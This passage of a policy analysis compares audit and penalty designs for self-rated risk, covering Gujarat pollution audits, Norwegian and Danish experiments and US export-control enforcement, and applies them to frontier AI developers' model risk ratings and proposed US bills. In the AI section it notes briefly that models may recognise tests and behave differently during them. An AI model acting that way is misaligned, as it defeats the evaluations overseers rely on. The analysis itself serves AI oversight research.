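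*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the FRONTIER Act as a national, risk-based framework. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the bill would require audits and transparency reports from large developers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which backs the bill, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that fixed rules can't keep up with AI. He wants competing independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

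Without binding standards, though, those verifiers may have to judge each developer against its own framework. An auditor of GPT-5.3-Codex would then have faced the same ambiguous clause that OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about. California's SB 53 has the same weakness. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the policy newsletter Policy Gradients. Transformer reports that none of the three proposals would now override stronger state laws.

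The MONITOR Act would go furthest in replacing self-rating, because a developer couldn't release an advanced model just by rating its risk as low. Prior review has been slow in export control. The regulator would have far fewer AI models to review than exported products, but each model would take much more work than a circuit board, and the government would need staff who could test models properly.

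The SAFE AI Act proposes evaluators inside the company, who could see the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from its public reports. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give them a reason not to rate their models' risk too low. Its 18-month delay is a serious drawback, because in the 18 months between Claude Opus 4 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's doubts moved from its lower biology threshold to the higher one.

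## Which audits catch or prevent wrong ratings

The three proposals in Congress differ over who should check an AI developer's assessment of its own model. Older regulators have had to settle the same question, and also decide how to select cases, who picks and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, and whether anyone checks the auditor. Randomised experiments in India, Norway and Denmark have tested some of these choices. The experiments covered pollution readings, hazardous substances in imported goods, and income tax, where companies and people also benefit from a favourable report. None involved export codes or device classes.

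### Auditors hired by the plants they audit

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its air and water, and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and can lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that might cost 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

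Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half the plants to the new arrangement and left the rest under the old one.

| | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
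| Who paid | The plant | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checked the auditor | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of readings unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

To find out how honest the old audits were, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some of the plants under the old arrangement, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that only 41% were. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. The auditors also reported fewer very clean plants than the colleges found,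 perhaps because writing down a safe number was cheaper than taking a measurement.

The new arrangement cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they passed fewer readings at the plants where the central pool paid them. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore can't be the only reason for the improvement. Changing who auditors answer to may help more than looking for more honest auditors.

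The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The changes probably depend on each other. Without repeat readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. The accuracy bonus has some separate evidence, because reported pollution fell through the first year and then jumped when the bonus began. But every auditor in the new arrangement became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused part of the jump.

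BIS ordered FLIR to carry out internal audits in 2021, which is closer to Gujarat's old arrangement than to the new one.

An accuracy bonus would be harder to design for risk ratings than for pollution readings, which have a true value that a second laboratory can measure ten days later. Two competent engineers may disagree about an export code because the rule is unclear, as the Commerce and Defense Departments did in 1999. An auditor paid for matching a second engineer's opinion would then have a reason to guess what that engineer thinks.

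### What the plants did about their pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower at plants under the new arrangement. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this result, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine, since those plants had a record of violations.

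The share of pollution readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit. It did so in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had little reason to care whether its auditor told the truth.

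About three in ten plants filed no audit in a typical year, and the researchers suspect that, under the old arrangement, these included especially dirty plants. Even an excellent audit of submitted ratings misses producers who never submit a rating, like the makers of the Dutch health apps without a CE mark.

Duflo and colleagues estimate the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. They followed the plants for only about two years and warn that the people repeating the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

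### Norwegian importers who audited themselves

In 2007 Norway's environmental agency began checking a group of about 2,000 firms that imported goods from Asia, such as toys and electronics, some of which were likely to contain hazardous substances. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) describes how the agency ran the checks as an experiment. The agency picked firms at random within categories based on size, product type and potential harm. It also randomized whether an official visited the firm and filled in the audit form or the firm completed the same form itself.

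By 2010 the agency had made 114 visits and received 420 self-audits. It found at least one violation at 54% of the firms that officials visited, but at only 30% of those that audited themselves. Firms were chosen for visits at random, so about the same share of each group should have been breaking the rules. This suggests that self-audits missed about 44% of offenders, or more if the officials missed some too.

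Telle called this "evasive reporting" in the 2012 version of the paper and "under-reporting" in the version published in the *Journal of Public Economics* (Telle 2013). The milder term seems better, because a firm that doesn't know which substances the law restricts can make an honest mistake on the form. The visiting official differed from the firm in both knowledge and motive, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

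The agency checked many of the same firms again the following year and found violations at 26% of them, compared with 41% of the firms it had not audited the year before. A visit reduced the later violation rate by 28 percentage points, and a self-audit reduced it by 12. But most of the agency's checks were self-audits, so some of these firms may have learned how to complete the form without complying any better.

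Before the audits began, the agency also wrote to some randomly chosen firms to say it would audit more often. The letters didn't visibly reduce violations. Firms that received one had slightly more violations than firms that didn't, though the difference could easily be chance. Telle suggests the letters may have had no effect because the agency usually starts with a warning, so firms can wait until an inspector finds a problem before fixing it. Some firms may also have ignored the letter.

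The experiment was small, covered one regulator, and did not record how serious the violations were. Telle concluded that agencies relying on self-audits should consider requiring approval from a consultant or the firm's accountant. The Gujarat results, published a year later, show that this can fail badly if the firm chooses and pays the consultant.

### Records kept by someone else

*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes a much larger experiment, with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

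The audits found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks and other third parties had reported directly to the tax authority, but substantial evasion on income that taxpayers reported themselves. Previous audits and threatening letters raised self-reported income but had no effect on third-party-reported income. According to Telle, the letters' effects were surprisingly small, even though some gave the chance of an audit as 50% or 100%.

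The same person might report wages accurately but understate income from odd jobs, because the tax authority already has a figure for the wages that would contradict a lie. Regulators could look for similar contradictions in risk ratings. A camera maker wants to advertise high resolution in its sales brochure and report low resolution in its export paperwork, so an official could compare the two. This kind of comparison would have exposed FLIR's error with its camera kits.

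The second record is useful only if whoever wrote it had different interests. In the Photonics case, the company said its Chinese customer had asked for the false destination, so the customer's paperwork might well have repeated it. Third-party records also work better for checking facts than interpretations. An employer can report what it paid someone, but a bank's or customer's records won't show what "directly related" means in the arms rules.

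None of these experiments isolates the effect of giving an auditor more access. The Norwegian visits come closest, but they changed both who filled in the form and what that person could see. The FLIR and Anthropic cases suggest that access matters a great deal, because some of the most revealing evidence in both was in internal documents.

### Random checks and targeted ones

A regulator that wants to catch as many wrong ratings as possible should inspect the companies it suspects. Suppose 50 of 1,000 device makers have chosen too low a class, and inspectors acting on tips find a wrong class in one of every four visits. They would find 25 wrong classes in 100 targeted visits, compared with about five in 100 random visits.

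The regulator would still need the random visits to estimate how many of the 1,000 makers have chosen too low a class. Those visits would also show whether following tips finds wrong ratings more often than picking firms at random. And a respectable-looking company that attracts no tips would still have some chance of a visit.

Small random samples often miss rare errors. If 5% of makers have chosen the wrong class and the regulator visits 20 at random, it has a better than one in three chance of finding no errors and might wrongly conclude that there is no problem.

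US customs officials combine random and targeted checks. Importers normally choose their own tariff codes. Officials check a random sample of import declarations to estimate how many comply, and they also inspect suspicious shipments. BIS could do the same with exports declared as EAR99.

Random inspections can miss the worst polluters. In a second experiment in Gujarat, run alongside the test of the new audit arrangement, the same researchers had the regulator double its own inspections at some plants and choose the extra visits at random. They reported in *Econometrica* in 2018 that compliance rose only slightly. They suspected that the extra visits were poorly targeted, because those visits found fewer extreme polluters than the ones the regulator chose itself. A regulator with few inspectors should therefore probably target most visits and choose enough at random to measure what it is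 missing.

### Swiss inspections of device makers and importers

Swiss law follows the EU's medical device rules, so makers of class I devices in Switzerland also declare their own class. In March 2023 the regulator, Swissmedic, reported that it had inspected 27 of these makers. Jaseph (2024) writes in a trade analysis, *Swissmedic reorg adds new focus on medical device market surveillance*, that Swissmedic's inspections in 2022 and 2023 found "significant non-compliance, especially from the manufacturers". This doesn't tell us how many had chosen the wrong class, because a maker can choose the right class and still have an incomplete technical file.

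Importers should provide a second check, because they must verify that a device complies with the rules before they sell it in Switzerland. This resembles Telle's idea of getting information from other firms in the sales chain. Swissmedic (2026) inspected 30 importers in 2025 and found deficiencies at 17 (57%). Fourteen had not fully verified their devices, nine had not made sure that their importer details appeared, and four had problems with storage or transport. Of the 232 devices reviewed, 51 (22%) had deficiencies. The rate was 26% for devices sold under the old rules and 17% under the new ones.

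So nearly half of these importers were not doing the required check properly. The true share may have been higher, because Swissmedic announced its visits, which gave importers time to fix problems, whereas the Gujarat colleges visited unannounced.

Swissmedic had also checked 30 importers in 2023, and saw "only minor improvements" two years later. The samples were too small to show that the first inspections failed. With 30 firms in each round, the share of importers with deficiencies could have fallen by 15 percentage points across the market without the drop appearing in the samples.

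The samples may also have differed in risk. Swissmedic's *Focus campaigns* says the regulator chooses topics partly from reports of suspicious activity and selects samples "according to certain criteria". If Swissmedic picked riskier importers in 2025, the rate could have stayed level while the market improved.

More importantly, the inspections may have worked at the firms Swissmedic inspected. In Norway, audited firms improved, while letters announcing more audits had no effect on the others. If the same is true of Swiss importers, Swissmedic could have corrected most of the first 30 importers and still found the usual problems at a new 30. To test this, it would have to reinspect some of the 2023 importers and compare them with similar firms it had never inspected, ideally choosing both groups at random.

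### Antibody tests that makers validated themselves

In March 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let companies sell antibody tests that they had validated themselves, as long as they notified the agency. These blood tests look for signs of past infection. The policy raised the same problem as letting companies choose their own export codes or declare their own products class I, which is how far to trust a maker that gains from a favourable answer. It differed from self-classification in that the companies were declaring how accurate their tests were and did not have to choose a risk class.

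Many tests reached the market within weeks. In May the FDA reversed the policy, requiring commercial makers to apply for emergency authorisation and setting minimum accuracy standards. Government scientists also tried many of the products on a shared set of blood samples whose antibody status they knew. Some performed poorly, and the FDA removed a number of products from its public list, but by then people had been using self-validated tests for weeks.

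If 5% of people have had the virus and such a test wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, about half of its positive results are false. An honest maker that had tried its test on only a few dozen uninfected samples could easily have missed an error rate that high.

The government's check was convincing because the scientists already knew the right answers and gave every product the same samples. Regulators could test auditors in a similar way by taking a few products whose correct code or class nobody disputes, attaching the wrong rating, and hiding them among an auditor's ordinary cases to see whether the auditor objects. An export auditor, for example, could be given a data sheet for a plainly controlled laser marked EAR99. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal, in which whoever hires the auditor secretly changes something to see whether the auditor reports it. Such a test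 would catch auditors who aren't checking the ratings, but it couldn't assess their judgement on products whose rating experts dispute.

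## Penalties, voluntary disclosure and guidance

Audits change little if companies face no consequences for failing them. In Gujarat, most of the pollution cuts came from the plants that the regulator was most likely to close. Governments that want more accurate ratings can raise the penalty for a wrong one, reduce it for companies that disclose their error, or make the right rating easier to work out. Penalties mainly affect companies that know their rating is wrong, while guidance mainly helps those that don't.

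### When a low rating pays

Suppose a company can save an amount S by under-classifying a product, and there is a probability p that the regulator will find out and impose a penalty F. The penalty costs the company p × F on average, so under-classification pays if

S > p × F

The regulator needs a penalty, F, larger than S ÷ p to remove the profit. If S is $2 million and p is 5%, F must exceed $40 million. If the regulator could raise p to 20%, F would only need to exceed $10 million.

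A company can't pay a fine larger than what it owns. If this one has only $15 million, no fine will deter it at p = 5%, and the regulator would have to catch more than 13% of such companies to deter them. A regulator may still be tempted to rely on F, because threatening a large fine is cheaper than employing many inspectors.

Prosecution, lost customers and a ban on exporting can all add to F. Nobody knows p for export codes, because calculating it requires knowing how many wrong codes went unnoticed. Each company acts on its own guess, and a company that has shipped under a wrong code for ten years without hearing from anyone will probably guess low.

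### Why large fines do little about ignorance

The inequality describes strategic under-classification fairly well. When FLIR negotiated a fee partly to get a camera under the 25% limit, the people involved knew where the limit was and what they would gain by staying below it. But a company that believes its rating is correct doesn't make this calculation, because it doesn't expect to pay F.

A large fine might still persuade that company to check its ratings. Say that there is a chance q that a rating is wrong, and that checking it costs C. A company that finds and fixes an error avoids the expected penalty but also gives up the saving it was unknowingly enjoying. If it cares only about money, checking pays when

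q × (p × F − S) > C

With S and p as before, a 5% chance of error and a $50,000 review, F has to exceed $60 million to make the review financially worthwhile. That is 50% more than the fine needed to deter a cheat. Many companies check their ratings out of habit or respect for the law, so the real gap between the two fines may be smaller. But a fine just large enough to deter cheating gives a company little financial reason to look for mistakes.

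A motivated reading falls between these cases. The company knows the rule is unclear, but its lawyers have persuaded it that officials would probably agree with them. A larger penalty might lead it to get a second opinion or to over-classify. Suppose a valve maker thinks there is a 10% chance that its valve needs a licence. With F at $40 million and p at 5%, the expected penalty for shipping without one is $200,000. If a licence costs $150,000 in paperwork and delay, the company will apply, even though nine in ten such applications are unnecessary.

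### A discount for confessing

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models how much less a regulator should charge offenders who report themselves. In the model, an offender can report and pay a sanction r for sure, or stay silent and face a larger sanction s with probability p. The offender reports if r is no greater than p × s, so the regulator should set r equal to p × s or very slightly lower.

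In the example above, r would be $2 million. A company that confesses pays $2 million for certain instead of running a 5% risk of a $40 million fine. The two cost the same on average, so the company has no more reason to break the rule than before. The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to examine companies that confess. If 100 of 1,000 companies are offenders and all of them confess, examining 5% of the rest takes 45 examinations instead of 50. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, because they know what they will pay.

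The right discount depends on how likely the offender was to get away with it. If the chance of being caught was p = 5%, the discount should be 95%. If the authorities already have strong evidence, the discount should be small. By this reasoning, Keysight deserved only a modest reward for disclosing its earlier exports, because it did so after the State Department had ruled against it. An excessive discount could also make deliberate under-classification profitable. If confessing cost only $1 million, a company could under-classify to save $2 million, confess and keep $1 million.

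Kaplow and Shavell assume that offenders know what they did, the odds and the penalty. They also assume at first that examinations are always accurate and payments cost nothing to process, but later drop both assumptions. When examinations are sometimes wrong, the regulator has to make more of them to deter the same number of people, so self-reporting saves it more. Processing costs reduce the saving. At p = 5%, the regulator must handle a payment from every offender instead of one in 20, so it saves money only if an examination costs more than 19 times as much as handling a payment.

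The assumption that offenders know they have broken the law matters most for classification. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that some don't, such as a company that doesn't know the law restricts one of its chemicals. Similarly, a discount won't persuade an exporter that mistakenly believes its laser is EAR99 to report a violation it hasn't noticed. The discount can help indirectly, by making exporters less afraid to check their classifications.

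### How BIS prices a disclosure

The maximum administrative penalty is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to BIS's *Penalties*. The dollar figure dates from January 2025 and still applies because the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 inflation adjustment, as Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) reports. Criminal penalties can reach $1 million and 20 years in prison per violation, and BIS can ban a company from exporting.

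The maximum fine for a large shipment is twice its value. If BIS catches 5% of offenders, the expected fine is at most 10% of the shipment's value, so a company making a 15% profit on a sale that BIS would never have licensed can still expect to make money. Prison and export bans may therefore deter such sales more than fines do.

BIS rarely starts from the maximum penalty. Its *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* sets a base penalty that depends on whether the company disclosed the violation and whether the case is "egregious". Officials decide whether a case is egregious mainly by looking at how deliberate the violation was, what managers knew, and how much it harmed national security or foreign policy. For one $10 million shipment, the upper limits on the base penalty are as follows.

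| Type of case | Company disclosed it | Company did not |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, before September 2024 | $125,000 | $250,000 |
| Not egregious, now | $5 million | $10 million |
| Egregious, now | $10 million | $20 million |

BIS then adjusts the base penalty for other factors, such as cooperation or the likelihood that it would have approved a licence. BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) explained that the old caps on base penalties were too low to be a deterrent in large cases. Under those caps, a company that disclosed an ordinary violation involving a $100 million transaction faced a base penalty of at most $125,000.

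Disclosure still halves the base penalty, as it did before 2024. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, that discount is too small for most violations. A company that compares only the fines with and without disclosure will disclose if it thinks its chance of getting caught is at least 50%, and raising both fines by the same proportion doesn't change that threshold. The real discount is often larger, since BIS frequently closes good-faith cases with a warning letter or no action.

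### Deciding not to disclose

Under the 2024 rule, BIS also treats it as an aggravating factor if a firm finds a significant apparent violation and deliberately decides not to report it. Previously, such a firm only gave up its discount. BIS had announced this policy in April 2023. The rule deleted a note saying that failing to disclose did not count as concealment.

If silence turned the ordinary case in the example into an egregious one, the company would be choosing between a certain penalty of up to $5 million and a possible one of up to $20 million. It would then disclose if it thought the odds of getting caught were 25% or more. It is unclear how often silence will have that effect. BIS added non-disclosure to its list as Factor D, but its paragraph on egregious cases still describes Factor D as "individual characteristics", the factor that used to have that letter. This looks like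 an editing mistake, and a company's lawyers could argue about which factor BIS meant.

A more serious problem is that the rule gives a worried company another reason not to look for violations, since it can't deliberately hide one it has never found. BIS partly offsets this by treating recklessness and wilful blindness as aggravating factors and by giving credit for a good compliance programme. It also typically disregards an acquired company's old violations when penalising the buyer for later ones, provided the buyer took reasonable steps to find, fix and disclose the old ones. That policy would have been of some use to United Technologies when it bought Rockwell Collins, although most of the problems there concerned the State Department's rules.

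BIS is lenient towards honest misclassification in particular. One wrong code can produce three violations in a single shipment: exporting without a licence, stating the wrong code on the export declaration, and stating that no licence was required. BIS generally charges only the most serious violation per transaction, and when it judges how serious a case is, it takes into account that one inadvertent error may cause a long series of violations. This seems sensible, because a heavier fine wouldn't have prevented a mistake the company didn't know about. But companies with a strategic motive will also describe their errors as inadvertent.

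A company can report a quarter's worth of minor violations, such as immaterial filing errors, together in a short document, and BIS aims to respond within 60 days. For significant violations, the company must send a full account within 180 days of first notifying BIS. The short form reduces the processing cost in Kaplow and Shavell's model, and this reduction matters most for violations too small to justify an investigation.

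### Higher fines and less help since 2024

In March 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to raise export fines substantially (Export Compliance Daily, *Expect 'Dramatic Increase' in Export Penalties, Commerce Secretary Says*, 2025). But in 2026 BIS still directed exporters to the 2024 version of its penalty guidelines, and the text in force that June, in BIS's *Administrative Enforcement Proceedings*, kept the passage about resolving good-faith mistakes with a warning letter or no action.

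A Senate bill from John Kennedy and Andy Kim, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, would raise the maximum fine to $1.2 million or four times the transaction value. The exporter with a 15% profit margin would then face an expected fine of up to 20% of the shipment's value, and would lose money by cheating if BIS imposed the maximum.

BIS has also fined companies that voluntarily disclosed violations. The law firm Troutman says the settlement with Exyte, which builds chip factories, confirms that disclosure does not protect a company from a civil penalty when the case involves a major policy concern. The firm warns that harsher treatment of disclosures may lead companies to fix problems internally without reporting them. In the model, such treatment would raise r without raising p.

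In September 2026, the think tank CSIS observed in *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* that fines were rising while government training and outreach for exporters had slowed. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, likewise describes a Commerce Department that emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry. This might deter more cheating, but it makes a company still using last year's export code less likely to learn that the entry has changed.

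### Whether disclosure policies change behaviour

BIS officials credited the 2023 policy with a large increase in voluntary disclosures. Levin, Houle and Onwuchekwa-Banogu (2024), in *Export Controls Experts Comment on Enhancements to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policies*, report the bureau's count of nearly 80% more disclosures of potentially serious violations in fiscal 2023 than in the year before. But fiscal 2023 began in October 2022, and BIS didn't announce the policy until mid-April 2023, more than halfway through the year.

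A later comparison is slightly better. Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at BIS, said significant disclosures rose by nearly 70% between the 18 months before the announcement and the 18 months after, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official Says*. But this is still a before-and-after count from the official who introduced the policy. The US also greatly expanded its controls on Russia and on advanced chips in 2022, so companies had more rules to follow and more violations to report.

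By contrast, when BIS introduced its fast track for minor violations in 2022, cases closed sooner but the number of disclosures didn't change, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported at the time. Perhaps companies respond more to the risk of a larger fine than to the prospect of less paperwork, but that is only a guess, since there is just one policy of each kind and no comparison group.

BIS also began rewarding companies for reporting others. A company whose tip leads to enforcement action earns credit it can use if it later breaks the rules itself, even in an unrelated case. Levin and colleagues cite a 33% increase in tips over eight months compared with the same months a year earlier. Tips raise p, which makes both honesty and confession more attractive.

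Better evidence comes from US environmental law, where the Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that regulators treated disclosure as a sign that a firm was policing itself well, and moved their enforcement effort elsewhere. Firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance, so they concluded that the lighter treatment seemed deserved.

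Toffel and Short's 2008 working paper, an earlier version of the work, makes this less reassuring. They found strong evidence that self-disclosing facilities with clean records improved, as measured by accidental toxic releases, but no such evidence for those with a history of problems. A regulator that rewarded every disclosure with fewer inspections would therefore be relaxing its checks on some of its worst performers without evidence that they were improving.

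These firms chose to disclose, and a firm that does so may already have hired a good compliance manager who would have reduced its pollution anyway. Other research on the same policy is less favourable. Among 178 chemical plants, emissions followed similar trends whether or not the plant had used the policy, and formal enforcement was the best predictor of cuts. The violations companies disclosed were also relatively minor and more often concerned paperwork than pollution. If exporters behave the same way, BIS will receive many reports of mistyped codes and few of deliberately misdescribed products.

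### Decision trees and worked examples

A decision tree breaks a rule into a series of questions, and each answer leads to the next question or to a rating. It can help prevent honest mistakes in which someone skips a step or overlooks an exception. WTTL's *Export Compliance Self-Disclosure Note for Academia* recommends that universities use Classify My Items, a BIS online tool with instructions for finding the right code. For a laser, the questions can be about wavelength and pulse length, which an engineer can look up. With a tree for its software, Keysight would eventually have had to say whether the software was "directly related" to military equipment, and it would have answered no.

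The maker of the urology app used official decision trees, but the Dutch researchers at RIVM still disagreed with the result. This is only one case, and a regulator could test a tree properly by giving 200 export clerks the same 20 data sheets, letting a random half use the tree, and comparing the two groups' errors. Even if the tree didn't reduce errors, it would leave a record of the company's answers, so an auditor could see where the reasoning went wrong.

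Worked examples are more useful for unclear words because they show how officials applied a rule to a particular product, ideally one close to the boundary. A company that wants a convenient reading then has to explain how its product differs from the example, which should make that reading harder to defend. BIS publishes some of its interpretations with identifying details removed. The newest in its *Advisory Opinions*, from September 2023, concerns the meaning of "gene" in one entry on the control list.

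The United Technologies case is some evidence that missing guidance causes errors, since the company's classifiers misapplied a rule that nobody had explained to them. The Raytheon case suggests that new guidance does little to correct old ratings unless somebody rechecks them. Examples in guidance can also teach companies which words to put in a statement of purpose.

### Official rulings and the cost of waiting

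A ruling gives the company an answer about its own product from the office that enforces the rule. Rulings are therefore the best remedy for a sincere dispute over a rule, and they also remove a company's excuse for reading the rule in its own favour. They can reduce over-classification too, because a company that suspects its valve needs no licence can have this confirmed.

The main drawback of asking for a ruling is delay. In GAO's figures from around 2000, the median wait was 39 days at BIS and 118 at the State Department. Suppose a company makes $50,000 a month in profit from a product and stops shipping it while it waits. It would forgo about $64,000 waiting for BIS or $194,000 waiting for State, although it may recover some of that later. A company that keeps shipping avoids this loss but takes the same risk Keysight did. Many companies that are unsure how to classify a product will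 prefer not to ask, especially if they think the chance of detection is low. Faster rulings might therefore improve accuracy as much as larger fines would, though nobody has tested this.

A ruling also depends on the applicant's description of the product. In 2013, the State Department ruled on a FLIR sensor described as having a working "handshake", which FLIR never managed to build. A ruling based on a false description can do more harm than no ruling, because customers and other officials will trust it. Officials could reduce this danger by asking for a sample, having an engineer sign the technical claims, and checking a random selection of products a year after they go on sale. They could also publish a short description of each product with its ruling, so competitors could object to anything untrue. Each of these checks makes the process slower or less confidential, so it would make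 sense to reserve the most demanding ones for products where a wrong ruling would do serious harm.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from punishment if it follows a set procedure, even if its answer turns out to be wrong. HMRC, the British tax authority, runs an online questionnaire, structured as a decision tree, for deciding whether a contractor counts as an employee for tax. HMRC promises to stand by the result if the user entered accurate information, which gives users a reason to answer honestly.

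US exporters have little protection of this kind, as Keysight found. Distributors of encryption products do have a limited safe harbour, because they may rely on the maker's published classification, but this can also spread the maker's mistakes.

A safe harbour probably helps most with over-classification, since a protected company has less reason to choose the strict rating just in case. It should also make companies more willing to look for honest mistakes. It does nothing to stop strategic under-classification, and a badly designed one would help cheats by showing them how to qualify for protection. The protection should therefore end once the company learns that its rating was wrong, or if it gave false information.

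### Which remedy for which error

The table below lists the most promising remedy for each kind of error. The experiments in it were on pollution and imported goods, so applying their results to product ratings requires inference.

| Kind of error | Remedy most likely to reduce it | What supports the match |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake about the product | A check by an outsider who measures or inspects it | Experiment: Norwegian officials found violations that self-audits missed, though some firms may have hidden them |
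| Honest mistake about the rule | Worked examples, with a decision tree for the simpler steps | Cases: United Technologies' missing instructions |
| Old rating that nobody rechecks | Regular sampling of ratings still in use, with a large discount for disclosure | Cases: RTX and FLIR found old errors through internal reviews |
| Motivated reading of an unclear rule | A fast official ruling, published where possible | Cases: Keysight and the Hamburg skin app |
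| Strategic under-classification | Auditors the company doesn't choose or pay, and a penalty above S ÷ p | Experiment for the auditors (Gujarat); reasoning alone for the size of the penalty |
| Over-classification | A fast ruling or a safe harbour | Reasoning alone |

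## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI ratings

The cases and experiments behind these remedies involve exporters, device makers, factories and taxpayers. Applying them to AI developers relies on an argument from analogy:

1. Exporters and device makers rated their own products.
2. They made errors because rules were unclear, checks were weak and a low rating saved money.
3. AI developers rate their own models under the same conditions.
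4. AI developers are therefore likely to make similar errors.

### How well the premises hold

Exporters and device makers usually rated their own products. The State Department classified FLIR's sensor instead, but it relied on FLIR's false description. An office that approved AI models would also depend on what developers told it.

The premise about causes is harder to establish. Unclear wording let Keysight and Dermanostic choose a convenient reading, weak checks let RTX's old codes stay in use, and FLIR had a commercial reason to get its camera under the 25% limit. But we know about these cases because something went wrong, and nobody has compared these companies with similar ones that had clear rules and strict checks, so we can't tell how much each condition contributed. No experiment isolates the effect of unclear rules. The evidence on weak checks is better, because the experiments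 in Gujarat and Denmark show that people report more accurately when someone else can contradict them.

AI developers clearly share two of the conditions. Their thresholds are at least as vague as the export rules, and outside checks are mostly voluntary. Their gain from a low rating depends on the threshold. If a model crosses a lower threshold, its developer must apply safeguards that it may already have built, but if the model crosses the highest, the developer may have to stop development. The temptation to underrate should therefore grow with the level. Anthropic's move from a high biology rating for Opus 4 to a low one for Mythos 5 could fit this pattern, but OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra doesn't.

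Developers who choose the higher rating under uncertainty may be cautious, or they may want a reputation for caution. A high rating also advertises a powerful model, whereas a valve maker gains no prestige from a stricter export code. Or the rating may have few drawbacks for the developer. Astra's rating did have a drawback, because OpenAI had paused some of its training, but California was already investigating the company, which gave it a strong reason to look careful. Outsiders can't separate these motives. A high rating that lost a developer a major customer would be better evidence of caution.

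The conclusion is therefore strongest for honest mistakes and motivated readings, which can happen whenever rules are unclear and checks are weak. It is weaker for strategic under-classification, since nobody seems to have documented an AI developer knowingly underrating a model.

### Measuring a model and measuring a laser

An engineer can measure a laser's pulse length and compare it with a written limit. Some AI thresholds are nearly as measurable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, sets one cyber threshold at a 50% success rate on hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. But the result still depends on elicitation. One team might give the model a single attempt with basic tools and record a 30% success rate, while another builds better tools and records 60% for the same model. Errors of this kind tend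 to make ratings too low, even when the teams are honest.

A model's measured ability can also rise after release, when users connect it to new software or find better ways to prompt it. A rating that was right at release may later be wrong even though nobody has changed the model. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which is not a problem for companies classifying lasers. Both differences make wrong ratings more likely in AI than in export control.

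Public scrutiny should reduce errors, because only a few companies build the most capable models, and journalists, watchdogs and rivals study each release. The Midas Project objected to OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex in the month the model came out, while RTX's wrong ratings persisted for years. But the public can examine only what developers disclose, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's rating for automated research were based on confidential data.

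### Thresholds that developers write themselves

Unlike an exporter, who can't change the control list, an AI developer can rewrite its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines what twelve such frameworks commit their developers to, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the framework defines the most risk the company will accept. The researchers, from the risk management organisation SaferAI, scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving less credit for "we may" than for "we will", and had colleagues review the scores for consistency.

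Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers call their benchmark aspirational, so the low scores partly reflect a demanding test. But a framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, which suggests most developers could improve a lot by adopting one another's practices.

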